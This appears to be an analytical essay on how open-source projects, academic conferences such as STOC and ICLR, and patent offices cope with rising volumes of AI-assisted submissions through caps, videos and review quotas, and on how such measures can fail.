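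Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project, limited submissions after its queue reached 500 open pull requests in October 2026. Contributors without permission to merge code may now have only three pull requests open at once. The project declines submissions from agents that work without meaningful human supervision, and it closes pull requests sooner when they come from prolific accounts that leave questions unanswered or reply with unedited AI text. It also moved automated tests to the contributors' own copies of the project. Tests that sometimes waited more than seven hours to start now start within minutes.

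The cap on open pull requests usefully ties each contributor's submissions to the pace of review, because a contributor can submit a fourth only after someone has dealt with one of the first three. But it doesn't limit the number of contributors. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and Lamb reports that the number of open pull requests is still climbing. The queue might have grown even faster without the limits, but there is no comparison to show how much they helped.

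Lamb has also begun to ask for changes more often, including on pull requests that another maintainer has already approved, because some maintainers seem to approve work based solely on what a coding agent tells them. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 after he asked for a version that people could follow. Such requests shift some of the checking to the author and shorten the final check, but they add a round of review.

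### Do caps on authors work?

Academic conferences have the same problem with papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027, after receiving about 800 in total in each of the two previous years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC said the limit was meant to keep volume low enough for meaningful discussion, and predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its list of submissions showed 1,665 papers in November 2026.

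The committee has 99 members. If three people read each paper, each member has about 50 to read, minus any that outside reviewers take. The cap may have kept the number from rising further, but it limits only the most prolific authors, and most of the growth could come from people who submit one or two papers each.

STOC also requires a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without one is treated as withdrawn, and the list of 1,665 dates from before the videos were due, so the final number may be lower. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The rule makes submitting more work for authors and gives reviewers a quicker check than reading a long proof.

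*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists in the field, welcomes this. It expects the video to show whether at least one author understands the paper and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. But it worries that reviewers will judge non-native English speakers by their talks, and that the cap of five will hurt students whose advisers are on many papers. A numerical limit like this can exclude good work as well as bad.

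A cap also has to be low enough to reduce volume. The machine-learning conference ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. ICLR acknowledges that the limit could have been much lower, but says it did not want to put junior researchers in large groups at risk on short notice. It also set a stricter limit, under which an author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference.

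Unlike a simple cap, the second rule ties submissions to review capacity. If a paper's qualified author reviews four papers, the submission supplies as much reviewing as it uses. But about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several. The rule would therefore have affected at most 8% of that year's submissions. It also gives experienced researchers a reason to put their names on papers they did not work on. According to STOC, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000, despite both limits.

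### Four reviews per paper

Instead of limiting volume, an organization can fix how much checking each item gets. At the ICLR conference, for example, Gan counts 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. Reviews rose sixteenfold over the same period, from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four since 2021. The conference achieved this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered to review.

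By the usual measure, then, people checked everything. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence in their own assessments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Both changes are modest. Reviews were shorter in 2019, at 404 words, and most of the fall in confidence had happened by 2023, before AI could have written many of the papers. A rapidly growing field also has many inexperienced reviewers, with or without AI.

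Word counts may also understate the loss, because AI-written reviews can be long and confident. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. If that is right, people wrote about three reviews per paper instead of four. The quota can be met without anyone reading the paper.

Patent offices provide better evidence that hurried checks let more through. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid, according to research that Naito cites. An examiner still checked every application, so the human-checked share stayed at 100%.

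Counting items also ignores differences in size. Naito compares a ten-page patent application making three claims with a 120-page one making fifty, and proposes limiting the total load instead of the number of applications. People can get around a cap on numbers by submitting larger items, and reviewers can meet a quota by spending less time on each one. Peer review has also let through faults that software could catch. About one in twenty papers accepted at two major conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Using software to look up every reference would leave the reviewers' time for the claims that only a reader can judge.
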